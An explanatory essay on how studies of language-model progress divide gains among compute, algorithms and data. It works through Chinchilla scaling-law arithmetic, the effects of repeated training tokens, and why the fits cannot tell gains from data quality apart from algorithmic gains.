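# Why the contribution of data is hard to separate from compute and algorithms in accounts of AI progress

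## What it means to divide AI progress among compute, algorithms and data

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from examples of text. Since 2012 such programs have improved enough to match experts on many written examinations, and researchers usually try to explain the improvement by looking at what developers put in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, lists three inputs: computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. However, most attempts to measure the inputs produce only two numbers, one for compute and one for "algorithmic progress". Data gets no separate share, although models need it.

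### Training a language model

Developers first cut their text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A learning procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

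The corpus is the body of text a model is trained on. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by early 2026. The recipe is everything else about the training: the architecture (how the layers connect), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the schedules and the settings. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture that dates from 2017 and displaced the older LSTM.

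Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but mainly continues text. Post-training makes it usable by training it further on example answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer and reward the model if it is correct. "Data" therefore means mostly web text in pretraining, and demonstrations, ratings and checkable tasks in post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Most measurements of progress still concern pretraining, where developers publish more figures.

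### Loss, benchmarks and ablations

Researchers measure a model's performance by its loss or by its score on benchmarks. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a given text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero if that probability was one, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Researchers average this over text that the model has not trained on, and some papers report the same quantity as log-perplexity. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right.

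Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so it is easy to fit a curve to, but the practical value of a given drop in loss is hard to judge. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret but change less regularly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealised link between the two. Let *L* be the part of the loss that better training could still remove, and suppose that a correct answer takes *T* tokens, each of which the model gets right independently with probability *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>. Accuracy is then *e*<sup>−*LT*</sup>. With 20-token answers, a loss of 0.05 gives an accuracy of 37 per cent. Halving the loss gives 61 per cent, and halving it again gives 78. Each halving would take roughly 90 times more compute on a standard fit. Real tokens are not independent, so the formula is only approximate, but it explains why the same improvement in a model can look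 large or small depending on how accurate the model already was on the test.

Researchers measure the effect of one ingredient with an ablation, in which they remove or revert it, train again and compare the results. *FineWeb2* (2025), which built a pipeline for preparing web text in many languages, trained small models in pairs, one on text that had gone through a given cleaning step and the other on text that had not. The two models were otherwise identical, with the same architecture, number of parameters and number of training tokens, so a difference in scores was probably due to the cleaning step. Testing every step in every language was impractical, so the tests covered nine languages, with a separate model for each.

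Researchers can test parts of the recipe in the same way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small model at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model encodes word order, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A better optimizer and a cleaner corpus share no natural unit, so researchers convert both into compute. Suppose an old method needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to reach a score of 60 on some test, and a new method reaches 60 with half of that. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gains made since some reference date. If the developer trains with the new method and ten times the original compute, effective compute grows twentyfold.

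Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure the same quantity starting from a fixed amount of compute. They compare a model's scores with and without an improvement at the same training compute *C*, then estimate the compute *C*′ that the unimproved method would have needed to reach the higher score. The ratio *C*′/*C* is the compute-equivalent gain. They devised this measure for improvements made after pretraining, and one of their examples is a change of data, in which other researchers trained a large model further on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific and mathematical text. The gain was about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. A compute-equivalent gain is always specific to a particular test, and the definition does not require the improvement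 to be an algorithm.

The gain can also depend on how much compute one starts with. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an architecture that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Because a single multiplier cannot describe such a change, Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute. The usual figure is the value of that function at one chosen scale.

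The idea of effective compute goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. For the years up to 2018, they multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They begin by naming data as one of three factors behind the advance of AI. Yet when they explain what it would have meant to "scale up" the models of 2012, they include the additional data that a larger model needs, so the compute term already includes that data.

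### Two terms, one of them a remainder

A typical study of progress starts from a list of published models, with the training compute, test score and release date of each. The researchers fit a curve that relates score to compute. Later models tend to do better than earlier ones with the same compute, and the researchers convert that surplus into a compute-equivalent gain and call it algorithmic progress, without having to observe any algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derives from such a surplus its widely used estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.

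Some researchers give a fuller label to the progress that compute doesn't explain. Fogelson and colleagues calculate effective compute from investment, hardware efficiency and a single growth factor for "algorithmic / data progress". Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divide the scores of 809 models among four terms: compute, progress shared across the field, the advantages of particular developers, and factors specific to each model. They count high-quality datasets among the developers' advantages, along with engineering skill and tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closer to treating data separately, and says that both its quantity and its quality matter. It gives annual growth rates of about fivefold for training compute, 2.5-fold for the size of training datasets and two- to sixfold for algorithmic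 efficiency, but no rate for data quality.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Ho prefers the term "software progress". It covers any reduction in the compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Ho says the best argument that data accounts for most of this progress comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge.

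In August 2025 Millidge proposed that forecasters who divide AI progress into compute and algorithms add data as a third term. Millidge argued that a large part of what they called algorithmic progress, though not all, was progress in data. In this account, developers had moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often machine-written text aimed at the skills they wanted, while architectures had changed rather little. Millidge argued from experience in the field and offered no measurements, but suggested training models with old and new recipes on old and new corpora, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

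Even with three terms, the credit can be divided in more than one way, because improvements interact. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from their separate ablations and got 21.7, but the measured gain from making all the changes together was 7.9. In such cases, the individual gains don't add up to the total. A common remedy is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, which averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose an old model scores 40, and would score 50 with new data alone, 46 with a new recipe alone, and 60 with both. Data adds 10 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its share is 12. The recipe adds 6 or 10, so its share is 8, and the two shares add up to the full 20 points.

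In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. Ho and colleagues report their ranges as 25 to 70 per cent for algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent for compute and 10 to 30 per cent for data. Data can therefore be given a share, but this one covers only the effect of using more data and doesn't measure whether the images were any better.

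### Four meanings of "the contribution of data"

A question about data's contribution to progress concerns a change between two dates. (Without any data there would be no model at all, which is true and not much help.) What changed can be any of four things:

- There may be more tokens. Developers train on a larger corpus of much the same kind of text, and normally spend more compute to get through it.
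- The tokens may be better chosen. Developers filter existing text, remove duplicates and alter the mixture of sources. The *FineWeb2* comparisons bear on this, since both models in a pair saw the same number of tokens.
- The tokens may be closer to the test. A corpus full of multiple-choice questions and worked mathematics prepares a model for benchmarks made of multiple-choice questions and mathematics, and the score can rise by more than the model's general ability.
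- People may have supplied new tokens: text, labels, demonstrations or tasks that someone made, as opposed to text that a model generated. Developers pay heavily for this. Ho's essay for Epoch AI puts the revenue of one data-labelling company, Surge AI, at over $1 billion.

A corpus can change in size, in how well it is chosen, in how closely it resembles the test and in how much human writing it contains, and a change in one need not change the others. A filter that keeps only web pages resembling exam questions makes the corpus smaller, better chosen for answering such questions and closer to the test, but adds no new writing. Using a model to rewrite web pages as textbook prose adds tokens but no human writing. Adding a few thousand solutions by professional mathematicians adds human writing but hardly changes the token count.

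Measuring one of these contributions therefore does not measure the others. If better filtering cuts the compute a developer needs by nine tenths, we still cannot infer how much the mathematicians' solutions contributed, and we cannot infer either effect from the growth rate of tokens. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of the test that Millidge had suggested, but they say they did not investigate expert-written or synthetic data.

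The division matters for forecasts. If compute grows more slowly, progress could continue through better data or new algorithms, unless those gains themselves depend on growing compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in its model that they do. If most progress in pretraining has come from better selection of human text, it could stall once developers have made the most of the finite stock of that text. Further progress would then depend largely on how far machine-written text can replace it.

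There are three competing accounts of what has driven AI progress. Patel and Han hold that progress in pretraining has come mostly from data. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the efficiency gains they can account for to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences among the most capable models to compute.

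## How counting compute also counts the amount of data

Mertens and colleagues give compute credit for more than faster or more numerous chips. Developers can spend training compute on a larger model or on more text, and the total number of operations does not show which they chose. Most accounts of progress therefore count growth in training text as growth in compute.

### Compute is model size times tokens

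Training takes two steps for every token. The model first computes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The learning procedure then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as the prediction. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) takes this rule from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

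If *N* stays the same, *C* can grow only if *D* grows. A developer who has trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens would have to run 14 trillion tokens through a model of the same size to use ten times the compute. The developer could also keep the 1.4 trillion tokens and train a model with 700 billion parameters.

In practice, developers use additional compute both to train larger models and to train them on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the combination of parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. All three of their methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. Each then grows roughly as the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute means about 10 times the parameters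 and 10 times the tokens, though by one method tokens should grow slightly faster, about 12-fold. At the annual rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, datasets actually grow 2.5-fold, close to the roughly 2.2-fold growth that the square root of compute would predict.

Kaplan and colleagues had given different advice in 2020. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in compute means about 30 times the parameters but little more than three times the text. So how much extra text comes with a given increase in compute has depended on which advice developers followed.

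Gopher, an earlier model that followed the old advice, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tests. In a study that records only compute, the two models have equal inputs, so the difference in their scores counts as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the change of advice was equivalent to using between 1.75 and 4 times the compute, depending on the scale of the model, and they describe it as a gain from a better scaling law. The new advice was an advance in knowledge, but it worked by getting developers to train their models on more text, so even a gain from the quantity of data is counted under algorithms.

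### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, which researchers now call the Chinchilla law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

No model's loss can fall below *E*, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and it shrinks as *N* grows. The third is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens, and it shrinks as *D* grows. Researchers estimate the five constants by fitting the formula to the measured losses of many models. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

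Once developers balance their inputs, the formula no longer gives data a separate share, even though it has a term for tokens. Each amount of compute has one best *N* and one best *D*, and substituting these into the formula makes loss depend on *C* alone. A researcher who then plots loss against compute gets a smooth curve, and the amount of text explains nothing further about the loss.

The measured benefit of extra text also depends on whether compute or model size is held fixed. If compute is already split optimally between parameters and tokens, using slightly more text at the same compute leaves the loss almost unchanged, because the benefit of the text is offset by the smaller model it requires. Adding more text while keeping the model the same size helps a good deal, but it also increases the compute used.

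### What a hundredfold increase in compute buys

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants give a loss of 1.94, of which the model-size term contributes 0.083 and the token term 0.163. This is the baseline for a 100-fold increase in compute.

If parameters and tokens both grow tenfold, the model has 700 billion parameters and trains on 14 trillion tokens. The model-size term falls to 0.038 and the token term to 0.086, so the loss falls by 0.123. If the developer has no more text and uses all the extra compute to enlarge the model, it has 7 trillion parameters and still trains on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model-size term falls to 0.017, the token term does not change, and the loss falls by 0.066. The remaining 0.057, or 46 per cent of the full reduction, requires new text.

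These constants are wrong, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. The published constants fitted these points badly, for two reasons. The original paper rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original researchers later confirmed. The new estimates are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

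The same calculation gives these results with each set of constants:

| Constants | Predicted loss of Chinchilla | Fall in loss, parameters and tokens both × 10 | Fall in loss, parameters alone × 100 | Part of the gain that needs new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published (rounded) | 1.94 | 0.123 | 0.066 | 46% |
| Original, unrounded | 1.92 | 0.115 | 0.067 | 41% |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 26% |

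The fall from model size alone hardly changes between the rows, so nearly all of the disagreement concerns the tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and the other two methods supported 20. By those constants, Chinchilla had too little training text, which makes more text look especially valuable. The refitted constants imply a ratio of about 20, which is a good reason to prefer them. They are still uncertain, since the standard error on *B* is more than half its estimated value.

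Data's share of the improvement also depends on how it is calculated. The figure of 26 per cent comes from first crediting compute with everything it could have done without new text. Because the formula is a sum, one can instead calculate how much each term fell when both inputs grew tenfold. By this method, the token term accounts for 0.043 of the 0.088 improvement, or 49 per cent, with the refitted constants, and 63 per cent with the published ones. No amount of compute would make up for the missing text, because even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would improve on Chinchilla by only 0.081, less than the 0.088 that the balanced run achieves with a hundred times the compute.

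### How far to trust the fit

The 26 per cent is probably too low. It relies on a prediction for a model with 7 trillion parameters and only 0.2 tokens per parameter, where the formula is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues left five models out of their main fit because their losses were far above the pattern, in some cases 70 per cent higher than those of models with similar compute. These five had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. The researchers could not explain the high losses, but if a shortage of text caused them, a real 7-trillion-parameter model would do worse than the formula predicts, and more of the gain would need new text.

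The formula may also have the wrong form. It adds a term for parameters to a term for tokens, which assumes that the benefit of extra text doesn't depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on a grid of 404 training runs and found that the benefit does depend on model size. Increasing both inputs lowered the loss by more than the sum of the two separate effects. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which lets the inputs interact, and this made prediction errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller. If the inputs interact, some of the gain can't be credited to either one alone.

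Better fitting would help only up to a point. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of scaling results, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and found many other constants that matched the data at least as well as the ones the standard procedure returns. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest training run in each set, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Extrapolating a hundredfold from Chinchilla, which was itself much larger than most of the models used to fit the formula, risks the same problem.

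The recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters has held up better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noted that the original paper's parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15 per cent. They refitted the formula under each interpretation and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. Developers can therefore have some confidence in the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. It is harder to work out how much each contributed to progress, because that requires knowing the sizes of the formula's separate terms at ratios far from those developers actually use.

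Many developers also depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose, because a small model trained on far more text is cheaper to run. The ratio gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that current practice goes as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a family of small models like these, most of the growth in training compute comes from training on more tokens.

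### Tokens processed and distinct text

*D* counts every token the model processes, including tokens it has seen before. A run that makes four complete passes, or epochs, through one trillion tokens of text has a *D* of four trillion. The difference between new and repeated tokens did not matter for Hoffmann and colleagues, whose models never reached the end of their corpus, but it matters for newer models such as GPT-4, which reportedly went through its text twice and its computer code four times, as Ho and colleagues mention. Compute and *D* can therefore both grow without any new data.

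How good a substitute is repetition? Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them on very small corpora for as many as 1,500 epochs. They proposed replacing *D* in the Chinchilla law with an effective number of tokens:

*D*′ = *U* + *UR*\*(1 − *e*<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>)

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The estimate of *R*\* was about 15. Four epochs (*R* = 3) are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, ten epochs are worth 7.8, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16. A direct comparison supports the four-epoch figure: a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained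 once on 178 billion distinct tokens.

Applied to the hundredfold example, the formula makes new text look almost dispensable. Suppose the developer needs 14 trillion tokens and has 1.4 trillion, and so repeats them ten times. The effective number is 10.9 trillion, and with the refitted constants the token term falls by 0.040, compared with 0.043 for fresh text. (The full formula also discounts parameters that exceed what the distinct text can support, so the total gain would be smaller than this suggests.)

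Later experiments suggest that repeated text helps less than the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues predicts. In that formula, the effective number of tokens levels off but never falls, so repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text goes up, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs and said that their formula does not cover it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the Chinchilla law, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*, where *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty therefore grows with the number of repeats (*R*) and with the size of the model relative to the amount of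 distinct text (*N*/*U*).

They then used each formula to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and trained the three resulting models. The plain Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The model chosen with the new formula had the lowest loss.

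*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements. It compares each model that repeated its text with a model of the same size that saw the text once and one that saw fresh text throughout. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, which agrees with the earlier finding that a little repetition does almost no harm. After that the value dropped faster than Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, once the number of epochs reached about 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)<sup>0.24</sup>. At 20 tokens per parameter that is 5.5 epochs, so the ten epochs in the example would be well past it. The largest models tested had about 2 billion parameters, so applying these results to a model with 700 billion is a large extrapolation.

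Chai and Xiong also calculated the best use of compute when the supply of text is fixed. With 500 million distinct tokens, the predicted loss was lowest for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, and any further compute raised the loss, however the developer divided it. Further progress in this setting has to be credited to new text or a better training recipe.

A better training recipe can get much more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues note that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. They trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute, and the usual recipe soon overfitted. They then strengthened weight decay, a standard setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately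 and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random masking to ordinary training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

So a calculation showing that part of a gain needs new text holds only for a particular training recipe. With stronger weight decay, a developer with spare compute could have got some of the same gain from the old text. Even with the same number of tokens and passes, models in Chai and Xiong's experiments differed noticeably in loss depending on whether the repeats were spread through training or came one after another.

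### How Ho and colleagues count data

The main estimate of algorithmic progress in language models treats the amount of text much as *C* ≈ 6*ND* would suggest. Ho and colleagues collected results for about 400 language models from more than 200 papers and used the 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, for which they had enough information. They measured performance by perplexity on three standard collections of text, two made from Wikipedia articles and one called the Penn Treebank. Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the loss, and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the model is guessing among.

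Their equation is a version of the Chinchilla law in which both inputs become more effective every year:

*L* = (*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup>)*e*<sup>−*at*</sup> + (*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>)*e*<sup>−*bt*</sup>

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which the two terms shrink even if *N* and *D* stay the same. They left out the floor *E* because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and found that including it made little difference to the rate of progress. From *a* and *b* they calculated how quickly a developer could cut parameters and tokens without losing performance, and multiplied the two savings to get the saving in compute. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the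 ten that predicted best gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounts for 58 per cent of that growth. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. Over nine years, the gain is about 190-fold with a halving time of 14.3 months and about 17-million-fold with one of 4.5 months.

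Ho and colleagues defined *D* as the size of the training dataset, ignoring repeated passes, whereas in the Chinchilla law *D* is the number of tokens processed. Any benefit from more epochs must then appear elsewhere in their equation, possibly as algorithmic progress. When they instead counted tokens processed and excluded models with an unknown number of epochs, the halving time was 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.4 to 20.9 months. When they kept those models and assumed one epoch for each, it was 9.1 months. They conclude that the choice makes little difference to the result, though the data may be too noisy to show whether it does.

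Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another among its causes. Suppose a network starts with a perplexity of 100. More parameters alone would lower it to 60, more text alone to 70, and both together to 42. Averaging over the two orders in which they could be added attributes 34 points of the improvement to parameters (59 per cent) and 24 to text (41 per cent). If a summary counts both as compute, it will attribute the whole improvement to compute, and a reader can't recover the share due to text.

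This is essentially what happened. The full calculation has four factors: more parameters, more data, more efficient use of parameters, and more efficient use of data. These are some of the results, in per cent, along with the sum of the first two factors. RNNs (recurrent neural networks) are an early architecture, and the LSTM is an improved form of RNN.

| Models compared | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Parameters plus data |
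|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 35.9 | 59.2 |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6 | 32.4 | 2.1 | 16.8 | 81.0 |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 18.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 48.7 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 95.0 |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 56.1 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 87.2 |

In their summary, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the gains to "compute scaling" and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. The figures of 60 and 95 per cent match the lowest and highest sums in the last column, so "compute scaling" here includes both parameters and data. More text accounts for two fifths of the gains they credit to compute in the comparison between the 2012 network and GPT-3, and nearly four fifths in the comparison between the RNN and the LSTM. They do say that the gains came from "scaling models and datasets", but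 people who quote the range usually mention only "compute".

Adding the two columns is reasonable for estimating how much progress came from greater scale and how much from better methods. It is much less reasonable for predicting what would happen if chips kept improving but the supply of text did not grow. That prediction requires the separate columns, where the share attributed to more data ranges from zero to 46.5 per cent, depending on which two models are compared.

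These shares are rough estimates. New methods and larger models tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The split between the two efficiency columns is especially uncertain, since neither *a* nor *b* differs significantly from zero when estimated separately. The data efficiency column also combines gains from better text with gains from better algorithms.

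### Image models, where data has its own column

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated data's contribution separately. They predicted the accuracy of image classifiers from training compute and the number of images in the training set, and allowed both to become more effective over time. When the training set grew between two models, they attributed 12 to 28 per cent of the improvement to the larger number of images. Between AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, and ViT-e, a large transformer, they attributed 41.6 per cent of the improvement to algorithms, 43.6 per cent to compute and 14.8 per cent to data. They attributed none of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet50 to data, because the training set did not grow.

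These figures can't be compared directly with the 32.4 per cent for GPT-3 to judge whether more data has mattered more for language than for images, because the two studies measure the contribution of data differently. One of the ways Erdil and Besiroglu estimated training compute was to multiply the operations per image by the number of images and the number of epochs. If a developer doubles the number of images and keeps everything else the same, compute doubles too. Their data column therefore measures only the benefit of a greater variety of images at fixed compute, and the benefit of the extra processing is counted under compute. The study of language models held the number of parameters fixed instead, so it counted the benefit of the extra processing under data. Part of the gap between the two studies must come from this difference, but the published shares do not show how much.

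## How better data is recorded as better algorithms

The formulas for compute and loss include the number of tokens, *D*, but nothing about what the text contains. A trillion tokens of forum spam and a trillion tokens of textbooks have the same *D*, and a model of a given size needs the same compute to train on either. If developers replace the spam with textbooks, their models improve even though *D* and compute stay the same. Most studies of progress attribute that improvement to algorithms.

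### The remainder method

Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives a simple example of the method behind these studies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. One can use the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among GPT models to estimate how many times more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the higher score. Spreading that factor over the years between the two releases gives an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. The two models differ in architecture, training text and post-training, and the calculation combines the effects of all these differences in one number.

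Larger studies do the same with many models, again without recording what text each one trained on. Some fit a line through only the most efficient models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, looks at models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed for a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Such lines are often based on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. As Ho's essay points out, a fivefold gain every month would be a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

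Ho and colleagues fitted a single formula to all the models they studied, so we can see which of its terms captures the effect of data quality.

### Why the fit cannot separate quality from algorithms

With *t* in years, the token term in their formula, (*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>)*e*<sup>−*bt*</sup>, can also be written as

*B*/(*D*<sub>eff</sub>)<sup>β</sup>, with *D*<sub>eff</sub> = *D* × *e*<sup>(*b*/β)*t*</sup>

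Ho and colleagues define effective data, *D*<sub>eff</sub>, as the actual number of tokens multiplied by a factor that grows over time, so a trillion tokens in 2023 count as more effective data than a trillion in 2015.

A token can become more useful for two reasons. Suppose that better filtering makes each token of a new corpus worth *q* tokens of an old one, and that a better recipe lets a model learn as much from one token as it used to learn from *r*. Then

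*D*<sub>eff</sub> = *q* × *r* × *D*

The loss depends on *q* and *r* only through their product. *qr* is 4 if the corpus is four times as good and the recipe is unchanged, if the recipe is four times as good and the corpus is unchanged, or if each is twice as good. With β at about 0.37, the token term falls by 40 per cent in all three cases, whatever the size of the model and the number of tokens. A researcher who sees only parameters, tokens, dates and losses cannot tell the three cases apart.

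Collecting data on more models doesn't help separate *q* from *r*. If *q* grows at a yearly rate *g* and *r* at a yearly rate *h*, then *qr* = *e*<sup>(*g* + *h*)*t*</sup>, and the fitted value of *b*/β is an estimate of *g* + *h*. With a thousand more models, researchers could estimate the sum more precisely, but every way of dividing it between *g* and *h* would still fit equally well. Statisticians say that the two rates are not separately identified.

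Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot show whether the need for data fell because the text was better or because algorithms made better use of it. They leave the question of how much each contributed to future research.

The shape of the curve could distinguish better text from better algorithms if the two changed it in different ways. For example, if better text multiplied the value of each token while a better architecture changed the exponent β, they would affect small and large corpora differently. But nothing guarantees that they work this way, and the available data aren't enough to determine how progress changes the curve. Ho and colleagues tried three versions of their formula in which the exponents could differ or change over time. These typically explained 88 to 91 per cent of the variation in models left out of the fit, compared with about 91 per cent for the version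 they preferred.

Recording a cause of progress makes its contribution easier to estimate. Ho and colleagues did this for the transformer. They noted which of their models were transformers (103) and which were not (127), added a term for the difference, and estimated that using a transformer was equivalent to having 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all the algorithmic progress they estimated over nine years. They had no similar record of the quality of each corpus, so their estimate for the transformer could include some of the benefit of better text if the developers who adopted transformers also tended to have better corpora.

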